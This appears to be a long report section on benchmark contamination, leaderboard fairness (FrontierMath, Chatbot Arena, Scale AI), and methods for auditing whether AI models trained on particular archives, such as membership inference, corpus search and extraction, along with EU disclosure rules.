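An evaluator who knew which 20 questions had leaked could drop them. The model would then get 40 of the remaining 80 right, or 50%, its true accuracy. Without access to the training corpus, the evaluator has to guess which questions to drop, perhaps using membership inference, a statistical test of whether a given document was in the corpus.

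Exclusive archives make it harder for evaluators to guess whether a model was trained on their test questions. A textbook publisher's archive might include the exam questions an evaluator plans to use, and only the developer with the licence could check.

A model that learned a court ruling from a licensed law report knows the ruling, and a test of knowledge can fairly credit it for that. But if the training data contained the test question and its answer, the model may be able to answer that question but not similar ones. Rewording the questions can expose some of these cases.

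Contamination is harder to define in mathematics. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom describe a spectrum that runs from reproducing a published solution towards combining known techniques in a way that can be legitimate research. They argue that testing under controlled conditions fixes several weaknesses in the evidence about AI and mathematics, such as unreported failures and undisclosed costs, but not contamination.

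### FrontierMath

In November 2024, Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, announced FrontierMath, a test made up of original problems that typically take a specialist several hours. OpenAI funded the test. According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, OpenAI commissioned and owns 300 problems and can see the questions and solutions for all of them except a holdout set of 50, for which it would receive only the questions.

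Most people learned of OpenAI's role the following month, when the company announced its o3 model. OpenAI reported that o3 had scored just over 25% on FrontierMath, while earlier models had scored less than 2%, according to Fortune (2025). Epoch AI needed OpenAI's permission to disclose the funding. It asked before the November launch but got permission only shortly before the o3 announcement. Even then, Epoch AI did not explain that OpenAI owned the problems and could read the solutions.

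Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known about the arrangement, although the contract allowed Epoch AI to tell them that the sponsor was an AI company. After a contractor complained publicly, Epoch AI's associate director, Tamay Besiroglu, apologised.

OpenAI staff denied training on the FrontierMath problems or using them to guide o3's development. In the discussion under the forum post *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI* (2025), Epoch AI described a verbal agreement that OpenAI would not train on the problems, and one reader urged Epoch AI to get the agreement in writing. No evidence has emerged that OpenAI broke it. But Epoch AI was still finalising the holdout set when it published its clarification, so it could not check o3's score when OpenAI announced it. A developer can also benefit from seeing a test without training on it, for example by using it to choose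 between two versions of a model.

Later results allow a partial check, because Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports separate scores for problems whose solutions OpenAI could see and those it could not. FrontierMath's Tier 4 is a later set of especially hard problems.

| Problems | What OpenAI could see | Number of problems | Solved by GPT-5.4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | Questions and solutions | 237 | 52% |
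| Tiers 1–3 | Questions only | 53 | 42% |
| Tier 4 | Questions and solutions | 28 | 25% |
| Tier 4 | Neither | 20 | 55% |

In Tiers 1–3, the model did better on the problems whose solutions OpenAI could see. In Tier 4 it did much worse on them, whereas a leak would have improved its results. Epoch AI found neither difference statistically significant. An older model, GPT-5 Pro, gave a similar result in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, solving eight problems over two runs, including five of the 20 that OpenAI had never seen.

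This is decent evidence against large-scale cheating, but the holdout sets are too small to rule out a modest advantage. With 237 problems in one group and 53 in the other, chance alone can easily produce a gap of up to about 15 points. A leak that added 8 points would probably go unnoticed, even though that is enough to change which company holds the record.

Epoch AI has since promised to tell contributors about funding and data access before they take part, and to publish this information. When it reports new scores, it now states how many problems and solutions OpenAI can see, and its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* carries a notice that OpenAI has exclusive access to part of the test. The Tier 4 holdout is also stronger than the original because it withholds the questions as well as the solutions. A company that has only the questions could still hire mathematicians to solve them.

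Access remains unequal despite the disclosure. Epoch AI may test any company's model on the problems and publish the results, but it needs OpenAI's written permission to show OpenAI's problems to Google or Anthropic.

### Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, began in 2023 as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley. A user types a prompt, two anonymous models answer, and the user votes for the better answer. The site then estimates a strength π for each model such that

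probability that model i beats model j = πᵢ / (πᵢ + πⱼ)

and converts the strengths into scores. On the usual scale for such scores, a lead of 50 points means winning about 57% of the votes, and a lead of 11 points means winning about 52%.

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) argued in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that a few large developers had big advantages on the Arena, even though it appears well protected from contamination because users write new prompts every day. They analysed two million votes on 243 models. Several of them disclosed that they worked for Cohere, a developer that competes on the leaderboard.

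Singh and colleagues first objected to private testing, which let developers enter several unreleased versions of a model, look at the scores, and release only the best. They counted 27 private versions from Meta in the month before it released Llama 4, 10 from Google over three months, and none from academic laboratories.

Picking the best of many scores rewards luck as well as quality. Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of one Cohere model, which scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097. The size of the benefit is disputed, and *The Leaderboard Illusion* gives inconsistent estimates. The gain from 10 private versions is about 100 points in a summary box, but the gain from 20 is about 50 in the main text.

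Arena replied that those figures came from a simulation with an arbitrarily chosen spread of scores. It estimated the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and said the gain shrinks to zero as new votes arrive. It also pointed out that the scores of the identical copies were within each other's margins of error.

That last point is true but doesn't answer the complaint, because a developer who picks the best score is exploiting the margin of error. The margins for the two copies were about 20 points either way. If a developer entered 27 identical copies with margins that size, the best score would be about 20 points too high on average. The Arena is right that voting after release would gradually reduce this error. So private testing probably helps developers most in the first days after a launch, when the press is writing about the new leader.

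The Arena first responded that it publishes a score only for the model an AI developer releases, which disappointed the software developer Willison. An AI developer that has seen all 27 scores can still choose which model to release.

The second complaint is closer to the subject of exclusive data. Each vote sends a real user's prompt to two models, and a developer that runs its own model can keep every prompt it receives. Singh and colleagues estimated each group's share of this data from the number of votes its models took part in:

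- OpenAI received 20.4% and Google 19.2%.
- All 83 models with downloadable weights received 29.7% between them.
- Another 41 fully open-source models received 8.9%.

The Arena objected that open models made up 40.9%. But the two open groups above add up to 38.6%, so the disagreement is mostly about which models count as open. The Arena also said it shows the best models more often so that users get better answers, and the largest companies tend to have the best models. This policy is reasonable for a website, but it gives the most data to the companies that are already ahead.

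The number of private entries also affects a developer's share of the prompts. Cohere's share rose from 5.9% to 19.4% when it went from one entry to three. Developers whose models run on another company's servers can ask for only 20% of the data from their own contests.

Old prompts are useful because people submit some of them again. Of the prompts Cohere received in December 2024, 7.3% reappeared word for word in January, or about 9% counting close paraphrases. To estimate how much Arena data helps, Singh and colleagues trained three versions of a model with 7 billion weights, changing only the share of Arena data in the training mix. They tested each on ArenaHard, a fixed set of 500 difficult Arena prompts, with GPT-4o as the judge, and on MMLU, a general exam.

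| Arena data in the training mix | Wins against Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate rose by 112% in relative terms, while the exam score fell slightly. The Arena replied that ArenaHard has no human voters and that the experiment shows nothing about the live leaderboard. Singh and colleagues had chosen ArenaHard because its rankings have a 98.6% correlation with the Arena's. But that correlation comes from ordinary models and might not hold for one trained on Arena prompts. The gain on the live leaderboard could well be smaller, but it is unlikely to be zero.

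The exam scores suggest that the extra data taught the model what Arena users prefer rather than new facts. A developer with a large share of this data could therefore climb the leaderboard without increasing its model's coverage.

Singh and colleagues recommended that the Arena publish every score, including those of private versions, and limit each developer to perhaps three private versions at a time. The Arena accepted neither recommendation. It said that any developer may test as many versions as its capacity allows, and that it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere itself. It did agree that if a developer had tested more than 10 versions in parallel, it would mark the score as provisional until 2,000 new votes came in. It also agreed to list retired models, after Singh and colleagues found that 205 of 243 models had stopped appearing but only 47 were officially retired.

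Constantin (2026) reports in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* that the Arena's paid evaluation service has reached $100 million in annualised revenue. The Arena raised $200 million in October at a valuation of $3.1 billion, according to HedgeCo.Net's *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026). Its customers presumably include developers that the leaderboard ranks, which would give it a financial reason to keep the largest ones happy. Credit rating agencies have had this conflict of interest for decades, because the companies they rate pay their fees.

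### Meta and Scale AI

Scale AI supplied several competing developers with training data that people had labelled or written. It also ranked those developers' models on its own leaderboards, using questions it kept secret. In June 2025, Meta agreed to pay about $15 billion for 49% of the company, according to Axios' *Meta finalizes $15 billion deal for Scale AI stake* (2025). The shares carried no votes, but Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, left to work on AI at Meta. Fortune reported that he would stay on Scale's board.

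Fortune described the main concern as Meta gaining a view of its rivals' AI development. For example, if a developer suddenly orders 50,000 worked examples of tax advice, its training data supplier can guess that the next model will be good at tax advice, and can probably guess that the current one is weak in that area.

Meta's rivals soon started to leave Scale. Google, Scale's largest customer, accounted for $150 million of Scale's $870 million revenue in 2024. It had planned to spend $200 million in 2025 but intended to end the relationship, according to Verdict, which cites Reuters. Microsoft and Elon Musk's xAI were also reportedly pulling back. OpenAI's finance chief said the company would keep working with Scale, but within days OpenAI confirmed that it was phasing the work out. Its spokesperson said Scale had supplied only a small fraction of OpenAI's data and the relationship had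 been winding down for 6 to 12 months, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Winds Down Involvement With Scale AI*. So Meta's investment may have had little to do with OpenAI's departure.

The rivals themselves ended the supply, whereas in foreclosure the supplier would have cut them off. They probably lost little knowledge as a result, because Google was already talking to other labelling companies about taking over the work.

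A developer has less control over who tests its model than a customer has over which supplier it uses. Scale's rankings depended on trust that no competitor could see its secret test questions, and Meta, a competitor, now owned almost half of Scale. No public evidence shows that Meta saw the questions or that Scale favoured Meta's models.

### Sales of evaluation companies in 2026

Developers have bought at least one testing company. In March 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it was acquiring Promptfoo, whose software helps businesses find security flaws in AI systems, and would build the technology into its platform for AI agents. Promptfoo began as an open-source tool for comparing prompts and models, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to acquire Promptfoo to expand AI application testing capabilities* (2026).

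Two other testing companies found buyers that do not develop leading models. Whiting (2026) reports in *Dynatrace Boosts Its AI Observability Portfolio With Arize Acquisition* that Dynatrace, which sells software for monitoring computer systems, agreed in August to pay about $915 million for Arize. Dina (2026) reports in *‘No shortage of AI for the Fortune 500’* that in September the software group Beacon bought Haize Labs, which looks for ways to make AI systems fail. Beacon plans to use Haize's work at 45 software companies.

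Three sales are too few to show a trend. All three companies mainly help customers test their own applications, so the sales hurt independent evaluation less than losing a public leaderboard would. Promptfoo's customers might still hesitate to use an OpenAI product to choose between OpenAI and Anthropic.

### Secret tests, fresh questions and outside custody

Keeping a test secret is the most common protection against contamination, but then few people can find the test's mistakes. In June 2026, Epoch AI released a new version of FrontierMath that addressed errors in 42% of the problems, correcting 135 and removing 12. Expert mathematicians had vetted the original problems, and some of the errors may have been minor, but thousands of readers would surely have found many of them sooner.

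Private test questions also become less secret with use. Many leading models run only on their developers' servers, so an evaluator has to send the questions there. Unless a contract forbids it, the developer can keep them and have its own staff work out the answers. The answer to a secret question may also already be public. Epoch AI reported that GPT-5.4 Pro solved a Tier 4 problem that no earlier model had solved, apparently by finding a 2011 preprint that let it skip much of the work. The problem's author had not known about the preprint.

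Fresh questions avoid some of this. For a test in October 2026, First Proof (2026) gave five AI systems ten research problems over four days and published everything less than two weeks later. The best system solved nine, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on its own solved seven. Thirty experts met for two days to mark the answers, which adds up to 60 days of skilled work. With only ten questions, one answer changes a score by 10 points, so a lead of nine to seven could easily be luck. The published problems are also of little use for testing later models, so First Proof has to find new ones for each round.

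Adamczewski and Bloom made answers cheaper to mark by requiring proofs that a computer program could check. They chose 68 problems that were still unsolved in August 2026, so there was no known solution to leak. Testing one model costs up to $300 per problem, or at most $20,400 in total. But GPT-6 Astra scored 3% and the other four models scored zero, so the test could not rank those four.

Evaluators can test a model's knowledge with new questions about old facts. For example, they can write new questions about a 1990s newspaper archive, which a model will answer correctly only if it learned the facts.

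*How to Fix the Chatbot Arena?* (Dominguez-Olmedo, 2025) proposes releasing all the Arena's data so that no developer has more than another. That would remove the unfair advantage, but every developer could then train for the leaderboard, and a high score would be even weaker evidence of how well a model does at anything else.

An outside custodian that no developer owns could instead hold the questions, run every model under the same conditions, and publish only the scores. It would need either the developers' model weights, which are among their most valuable secrets, or a contract that bars developers from keeping copies of the questions it sends them. Epoch AI already acts as a custodian for the problems it withholds from OpenAI.

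Someone also has to pay the custodian. Epoch AI approached several possible funders before it agreed to work with OpenAI, which suggests that neutral funding was scarce. Charging every developer a fee would be fairer than relying on a single sponsor, though small developers might not be able to afford it. Scale AI's history suggests that the custodian should also have to hand the questions to someone else if a developer buys a stake in it.

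### Checking claims about content that the evaluator cannot read

All these remedies depend on the evaluator knowing the right answers, which may not be the case with an exclusive archive. Suppose a model makes 100 claims about events that a closed newspaper archive covers. An evaluator without a subscription can check 40 of them against open sources and finds that 36 are correct. The model's accuracy could then be anywhere from 36%, if the other 60 claims are all wrong, to 96%, if they are all right.

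The model got 36 of the 40 checkable claims right, but its accuracy on the other 60 is probably lower than 90%. The evaluator could check those 40 because other sources repeat them, and models learn repeated facts more reliably. The other 60 are the facts that make the archive valuable. The same caution applies to Saeed and Razniewski's AI-written encyclopedias, whose accuracy they checked against Wikipedia.

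The evaluator could buy access to the archive, but a subscription for human readers may not allow copying thousands of articles into a test. The owner could check the answers instead, as Bonnier News did when its researchers tested a model on the company's articles. But an owner that hopes to sell its archive to AI developers benefits if the results make the archive look useful.

More practically, the owner could let an evaluator read a random sample of, say, 200 articles. The evaluator would write the questions, mark the answers, and publish the scores with a few examples. With one question per article, a score of 70% would have a margin of error of about 6 points either way. Other researchers still could not repeat the test without the owner's permission, just as nobody can recheck most of FrontierMath without OpenAI's permission.

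## Audits of training corpora, open and closed

If a developer has published a model's training corpus, outsiders can search it to check whether the model trained on a particular archive. The Allen Institute for AI publishes the corpora for its OLMo language models. Most commercial developers keep theirs private, so auditors have to query the model and infer from its answers what it trained on. Querying reveals much less than searching the corpus, and is weakest for the rare material that makes an exclusive archive valuable.

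### Searching an open corpus

A corpus of trillions of tokens is too large to read through for every question, so auditors build an index. *Infini-gram* (2024) describes one kind, called a suffix array. Take the five-word corpus "the cat saw the dog". Software lists the text that begins at each word and sorts the list alphabetically:

1. cat saw the dog
2. dog
3. saw the dog
4. the cat saw the dog
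5. the dog

Sorting puts both occurrences of "the" next to each other. To find a phrase, the software looks at the middle of the list, works out which half must contain the phrase, and repeats with that half. A list of 4.6 trillion entries takes about 43 steps. The text and its index together need seven bytes per token, or about 32 terabytes for a corpus of that size. *Infini-gram mini* (2025) presents a different index that takes 7% as much space, along with a website where anyone can search.

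*OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) uses a suffix array to connect a model's answers to its training text. It finds every passage in an OLMo model's answer that also appears word for word in the corpus, keeps the longest and most unusual ones, and retrieves up to ten documents for each. This takes about 4.5 seconds for a typical answer. If the model writes that the Space Needle was built for the 1962 World's Fair, a user can open a web page from the corpus that contains the same words and judge whether to trust the page.

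Liu and colleagues warn that a match doesn't show that the document caused the answer. The model may have learned the fact from other pages that word it differently, which an exact search would miss. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) shows that exact matching can also fail when the variables in a piece of code are renamed. Renaming broke the long matches into short fragments that many documents share, and OLMoTrace no longer ranked the true source first.

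An auditor could still use an index to estimate how much of an archive the open web repeats, a question the example with 100 facts did not answer. The auditor would sample facts from the archive, search the rest of the corpus for the names and figures in each, and read the results to see whether any of them states the fact.

### The abuse images in LAION-5B

The best-known discovery from an open corpus came from LAION-5B, a public index of billions of online images and their captions that developers used to train image generators such as Stable Diffusion. In December 2023, Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse* reported that the index included child sexual abuse material. Researchers identified 3,226 suspected items, and outside organisations confirmed 1,008 of them, according to 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images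 Removed*.

Until then, according to Fortune (2023), anti-abuse researchers had thought that some image generators produced such material only by combining what they had learned from adult pornography and harmless photographs of children. That inference from the generators' output was reasonable but incomplete. The suspected items made up fewer than one in a million of the dataset's images, a share that nobody could have measured by studying the output.

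LAION, the organisation behind the dataset, withdrew it. According to The Decoder, it released a new version in August 2024 without 2,236 links that matched lists from child-protection groups and other partners, including the 1,008 confirmed ones. Matching against lists removes only material that someone has already identified, and cleaning a dataset doesn't change models already trained on it.

Artists can search the LAION datasets for their own work on the site Have I Been Trained. *Copyright in AI Pre-Training Data Filtering* (2025) points out that artists learn their work was used only after it has happened, and that an opt-out request affects only future versions.

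### Testing a model without its corpus

Membership inference relies on the tendency of a model to predict a document slightly better after training on it. A typical test has four steps:

1. The auditor runs the document through the model and measures how confidently it predicts the text, using the same token probabilities as perplexity.
2. The auditor corrects for difficulty, since any model predicts a standard legal notice better than a poem. A simple correction uses the amount by which a compression program can shrink the text. A stronger one subtracts the confidence of a reference model, a similar model that did not train on the document.
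3. The auditor repeats this for comparable documents that the model cannot have seen, such as ones published after its training ended.
4. The auditor sets a threshold that only a few of the unseen documents exceed, perhaps 1%, and flags any document that scores higher.

Researchers often summarise such a test by its AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen training document scores higher than a randomly chosen unseen one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect test gives 1.

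### OpenAI's models and O'Reilly's books

*Beyond Public Access in LLM Pre-Training Data* (Rosenblat, O'Reilly and Strauss, 2025) used a variant of this method to test whether OpenAI's models recognised paywalled books from the technical publisher O'Reilly Media. OpenAI had no licence for the books. The researchers divided 34 of them into 13,962 paragraphs and had Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet write three paraphrases of each. They then asked OpenAI's models to pick the original from among the paraphrases, repeating the question with the options in all 24 orders.

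Guessing would pick the original 25% of the time. GPT-4o picked it 78% of the time even for books published after its training data ended, probably because capable models are good at telling human writing from a machine's paraphrase. Evidence of training therefore comes from a model doing better on older books, which it might have trained on, than on newer ones.

| Model | AUC on paywalled text (95% interval) | AUC on free previews (95% interval) |
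|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.82 (0.60–0.96) | 0.64 (0.36–0.93) |
| GPT-4o Mini | 0.56 (0.28–0.83) | 0.55 (0.20–0.84) |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.54 (0.28–0.77) | 0.64 (0.39–0.86) |

The intervals are wide because the researchers scored whole books and had few of them. The comparison for GPT-4o used 19 older books and only five newer ones. An AUC of 0.82 means that GPT-4o recognised the older book more often than the newer one in about 78 of the 95 possible pairs. When the researchers shuffled the older and newer labels, they got a score that high only 1.4% of the time.

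Parts of two of the five newer books were online as early drafts before GPT-4o's training data ended. If OpenAI trained on those drafts, the study understates the difference.

The gap between paywalled text and free previews is less informative than it looks because previews consist largely of chapter introductions, which differ in style from the rest. When Rosenblat and colleagues compared the last free passage in each chapter with the first paywalled one, GPT-4o scored 0.80 on the free text and 0.74 on the paywalled text.

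This is fair evidence that GPT-4o trained on text from at least some of the books, but it doesn't show how OpenAI got the text. The pirate library LibGen held all of the books, and other websites may have quoted them. Tim O'Reilly, one of the three researchers, is chief executive of the publisher, whose foundation paid for part of the work.

### Tests that detect dates instead of training

Many earlier membership tests reported high scores because they compared old documents with new ones. *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models* (2024) showed that a simple program could often separate the two groups without querying the model, by using dates or small differences in how researchers had collected the texts. *SoK* (2024) found strong differences of this kind in all six datasets it examined, which ranged from books to research papers.

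*LLM Dataset Inference* (2024) compared Wikipedia articles that a model had not trained on with articles written after 2023. The tests for training data still separated the two groups, so they were detecting the age of the articles.

The O'Reilly study is less vulnerable to this problem because the model compares each paragraph with paraphrases of the same paragraph. Rosenblat and colleagues also tried false cutoff dates. With earlier dates, GPT-4o's scores on individual paragraphs were 0.53 to 0.58, compared with about 0.64 for the real date. Some later dates produced higher scores than the real one, which the researchers attribute to the two books with early drafts. With only five newer books, it is hard to be sure.

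Most of the signal disappears when researchers match the two groups carefully. Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *OLMo-Detect*, matched documents on wording and, where they could, on date and quality. They ran 18 tests on OLMo models with 1 to 32 billion weights, and the best test reached an average AUC of only 0.68. Scores rose with model size up to 13 billion weights and then levelled off. When they deliberately mismatched the documents, some scores moved by as much as 0.42, enough to make a useless test look excellent.

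In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) tested whether better reference models would improve membership inference attacks. They trained more than 4,000 reference models, with up to a billion weights each. The attacks' AUC stayed below 0.7 for models trained with one pass over a corpus of the size a standard rule recommends for them. It reached about 0.75 for one model trained with a single pass over a smaller corpus, and about 0.8 for a model trained with ten passes over its corpus.

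*Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (2024) offers two explanations for the attacks' poor performance. One document among billions, processed once, may leave hardly any trace in the model. Documents outside the corpus also share many phrases with documents inside it, which makes the two harder to tell apart.

### One document and a whole archive

Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) report the most informative experiment for an archive's owner in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*. They repeated the last main stage of training for an OLMo model with a billion weights, changing about 0.1% of the data. For each of 7,814 pairs of similar documents, a coin flip decided which one went into the corpus. Their reference was the Allen Institute's own model, which was trained on the same data in the same order apart from those changes and was a closer match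 than any outside auditor would have.

Training on a document once made each correct token only about 2% more probable on average. With one threshold for all subjects, the main test caught 3.8% of the inserted documents and wrongly flagged 1% of the others. If an auditor ran it on 10,000 documents, 100 of which were in the corpus, it would correctly flag about four and wrongly flag about 99. The test worked much better on repeated documents, and caught most of those that the model had processed between four and eight times.

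Evidence also accumulates across documents. With 13 matched pairs, the researchers had an 80% chance of detecting that the model had trained on the collection. They needed 14 pairs when the reference model had processed the data in a different order, and 87 when it was an earlier version of the model under test. A publisher has thousands of articles, so testing a whole archive looks much more promising than testing one article.

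The publisher also needs a good reference model and comparable articles that it is sure no developer copied. Few publishers have such articles, and companies that keep their corpora secret rarely release anything that could serve as a reference model.

Audits can also mistake related documents for training data. Banaei and colleagues found that training a model on some research papers from the online repository arXiv also made it better at predicting arXiv papers they had not inserted into the training data. This indirect gain was almost twice the additional gain from training on a paper itself. A developer that licensed one medical publisher's journals could therefore appear to have used a competitor's as well, unless the auditor could compare them with articles from the competitor that the model had not been trained on.

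Owners can prepare for a test by planting markers in their text. *Subtle Injection for Ground-truth Inference of LLM Training Data* (2026) proposes hiding sequences that readers don't notice, then checking whether a later model recognises them. Because the owner chooses the markers, it can calculate the test's false positive rate. Giving each licensee a different marker could also help trace the source of a leaked copy. However, markers don't help with articles that developers have already collected, and a developer might remove the markers when it cleans its data.

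### Text that models can reproduce

Sometimes a model reproduces a long passage, which is much stronger evidence that the passage was in its training data. *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (Cooper, 2026) distinguishes memorization, in which the weights store a passage in some form, from extraction, which is getting the model to output it. Researchers usually require a match of at least 50 tokens, or about 37 words, before they rule out coincidence.

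*Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) tested four commercial models from 2025 and recovered about 96% of the first Harry Potter book from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 77% from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70% from Grok 3 and 4% from GPT-4.1. Each figure comes from the settings that worked best for that model, so the figures cannot be used to rank the developers. Most of the experiments, which covered eleven books under copyright, recovered 10% or less. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 models on 200 books and likewise found that most of the models had not memorized most of the books, though Llama 3.1 70B had memorized a few completely.

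Some larger claims rest on weaker methods. One study reported recovering up to 85–90% of a book, but it counted any five-word match and could pool about 100 times as much generated text as the book contained. Cooper argues that many of those matches could be common phrases or could come from the detailed plot summaries in the prompts. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) recommends running the same procedure on text the model can't have seen. One published method got Llama 2 to reproduce a famous quotation from the hockey player Wayne Gretzky, but it worked just as well on a remark the basketball player Jalen Brunson made in 2026, years after the model was trained.

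Failure to reproduce a text is not evidence that the model never trained on it. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) cites estimates that models memorize between 0.1% and 10% of the sequences in their corpora. *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (2026) measured how much repetition matters, using models whose corpora are open. Given the start of a passage from its corpus, the model that Kandpal and colleagues trained on openly licensed text continued it word for word 0.9% of the time if the passage occurred once and 48.5% of the time if it occurred ten or more times, although the researchers had only 26 passages that occurred that often.

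Extraction therefore works best on famous books that many websites quote, and worst on articles that exist only in one closed archive. Membership inference doesn't make up for this weakness. Hayes and colleagues took the 1,000 documents that their test most confidently marked as training data. Of these, 713 were training data, compared with about 500 expected by chance, but the researchers could not extract any of them with a realistic number of attempts.

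### Why outside tests cannot establish exclusivity

| Question about an archive | With a searchable corpus | With only the model |
|---|---|---|
| Did the model train on a given document? | Yes, if the wording is unchanged | Sometimes, mainly for text the corpus repeats |
| Did it train on the archive at all? | Yes | Sometimes, with good comparison documents |
| Was the archive absent? | Exact copies can be ruled out | No |
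| What share of the corpus did it make up? | Yes | No |
| Did the developer have a licence, and was it exclusive? | No | No |

To show that only one model was trained on certain content, an auditor has to show that the content is absent from rivals' corpora. Tests of a closed model cannot prove this. A low score might mean that the model was never trained on a newspaper's archive, or that it was trained on each article only once and retained little. An auditor might therefore find good evidence that one developer used the archive but be unable to tell whether others did too.

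Neither method can reveal contract terms, because an article looks the same in a corpus whether the developer licensed it, crawled it or took it from a pirate library. A corpus search also misses material that a product retrieves when a user asks a question, and many recent deals cover this kind of retrieval.

### Letting outsiders query a closed corpus

Developers could let researchers search their training corpora without giving them copies. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (Beers and Toner, 2025) describes software from the nonprofit OpenMined that lets a researcher query a company's private data. The company reviews the researcher's code, runs it on its own server, and returns only the result.

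In 2023, OpenMined worked with the French video site Dailymotion to let researchers study its recommendations without seeing the underlying records. The researchers wrote their code using mock data, and Dailymotion ran it on the real records. They found that the site's algorithm did not disproportionately promote sexually suggestive videos.

A later trial with Anthropic and Britain's AI Safety Institute used a secure enclave, a sealed part of a computer that can prove which program it ran. Anthropic supplied a model, the institute supplied test questions, and the enclave was designed to hide each side's material from the other. The evaluation took less than two hours, but both sides used public stand-ins, including the small 2019 model GPT-2, because the aim was to test the procedure.

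Neither trial searched the training corpus of a commercial language model, though the method could be adapted for that. An auditor might ask how many documents came from a certain publisher, or how many of 500 sample facts appear outside that publisher's archive. But the software can't make a company answer. In the trials so far, the owner could refuse any question. Beers and Toner want legislation to require answers to important ones.

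A developer could also run the search on an incomplete copy of its corpus. Cryptographers hope to prevent this with zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes a design called ZkAudit, in which the developer publishes a sealed fingerprint of its dataset and weights and proves that training on that dataset produced those weights. Auditors can then request calculations over the sealed material. But Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *zkLLMPoT*, consider the computation needed to prove the whole training process of a large language model prohibitive. Their method requires less computation and proves how well a sealed model predicts texts that an auditor chooses. This could give auditors reliable confidence scores for membership inference, but it would not reveal the corpus.

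*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) describes a more practical method, in which software records a fingerprint of the data and weights at every update during training, then repeats a random sample of updates to check that the records are accurate. The software added at most 19% to training time and 11% to memory use for a model with two billion weights. If the developer releases the weights, outsiders can check that a particular text was not in the corpus while the corpus stays private, but they can't do this for a model available only as an online service.

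The random checks are better at catching extensive cheating than a single falsified update. If the software repeats 1% of updates and a developer has falsified 300 of them, there is only about a 5% chance that all 300 go undetected. A single falsified update would go undetected 99% of the time, and it could contain a small archive, since each update processed about two million tokens in the OLMo training run that Banaei and colleagues repeated.

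Even an accurate training record doesn't show where the text came from. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026) notes that the developer chooses the data a proof of training covers, and suggests that data suppliers could digitally sign the records they provide. Publishers could sign their articles too, but nobody has yet shown how to make such a scheme efficient and secure.

Confidentiality clauses in licences may be a smaller obstacle to an audit than they seem if they cover only the price and other terms, because counting a publisher's articles in a corpus reveals neither. A clause that keeps the deal itself secret is harder to accommodate, because the count alone could reveal the deal. If a licence allows the developer to use the archive only for training, running an auditor's search over it could also breach the licence.

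A developer could keep some deals secret by reporting the combined share of its corpus that it holds under exclusive licences, without naming any owner. That works for news, which has many possible sellers, but a figure for one country's court reports would identify the only company that sells them. Auditors would also have to limit follow-up questions, because subtracting one total from another can reveal a single publisher's contribution.

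New contracts could permit such searches. Publishers have a reason to ask for this, because a search of the corpus could also show whether a developer had kept using an archive after its licence ended.

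## Disclosure laws and court inspection: what outsiders can obtain

Until developers agree to such searches, outsiders depend on what laws, lawsuits and voluntary reports reveal. Anyone studying exclusive data needs to know which sources one model trained on and another did not. None of these routes has yet given the public that comparison for the leading models, and the EU's rules would not provide it even if every developer complied fully.

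### The EU's form

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose AI models to publish a summary of their training content. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the summary must be public by the time a model reaches the EU market. If the developer later trains the model on more data, it must update the summary every six months, or sooner after a major change.

The Commission supplies the form. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, describe six pages in three sections. The first identifies the developer and the model, the second covers data sources, and the third covers copyright opt-outs and the removal of illegal content. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) requires much more detail about some sources than others:

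| Kind of data | What the developer must disclose |
|---|---|
| Public datasets | Names of the large ones, and a general description of the rest |
| Content licensed from rights holders | Whether any licence exists, and whether it covers text, images or other media |
| Other private datasets | Names of those already publicly known, and a general description of the rest |
| Web pages it crawled | Names of its crawlers, and the top 10% of domains by amount of content |
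| Users' data | Whether it used any, and a general description of the services that collected it |
| Synthetic data | The AI models that generated it |

Developers report the size of the corpus only in broad ranges. One range for text runs from a billion to ten trillion tokens. The think tank Open Future complains in *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough* that the Commission chose such ranges over the precise figures Open Future had proposed.

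The row on licensed content matters most here. In the example with 100 facts, three developers each bought exclusive access to a different archive. If all three archives were text, all three developers would report on the form that they have a licence and that it covers text. A reader could not tell which archive any of them had, or that the licences were exclusive.

The Commission allows this partly to protect trade secrets. It also makes some sense in a law meant to help copyright owners enforce their rights, because owners who have signed a licence already know about it.

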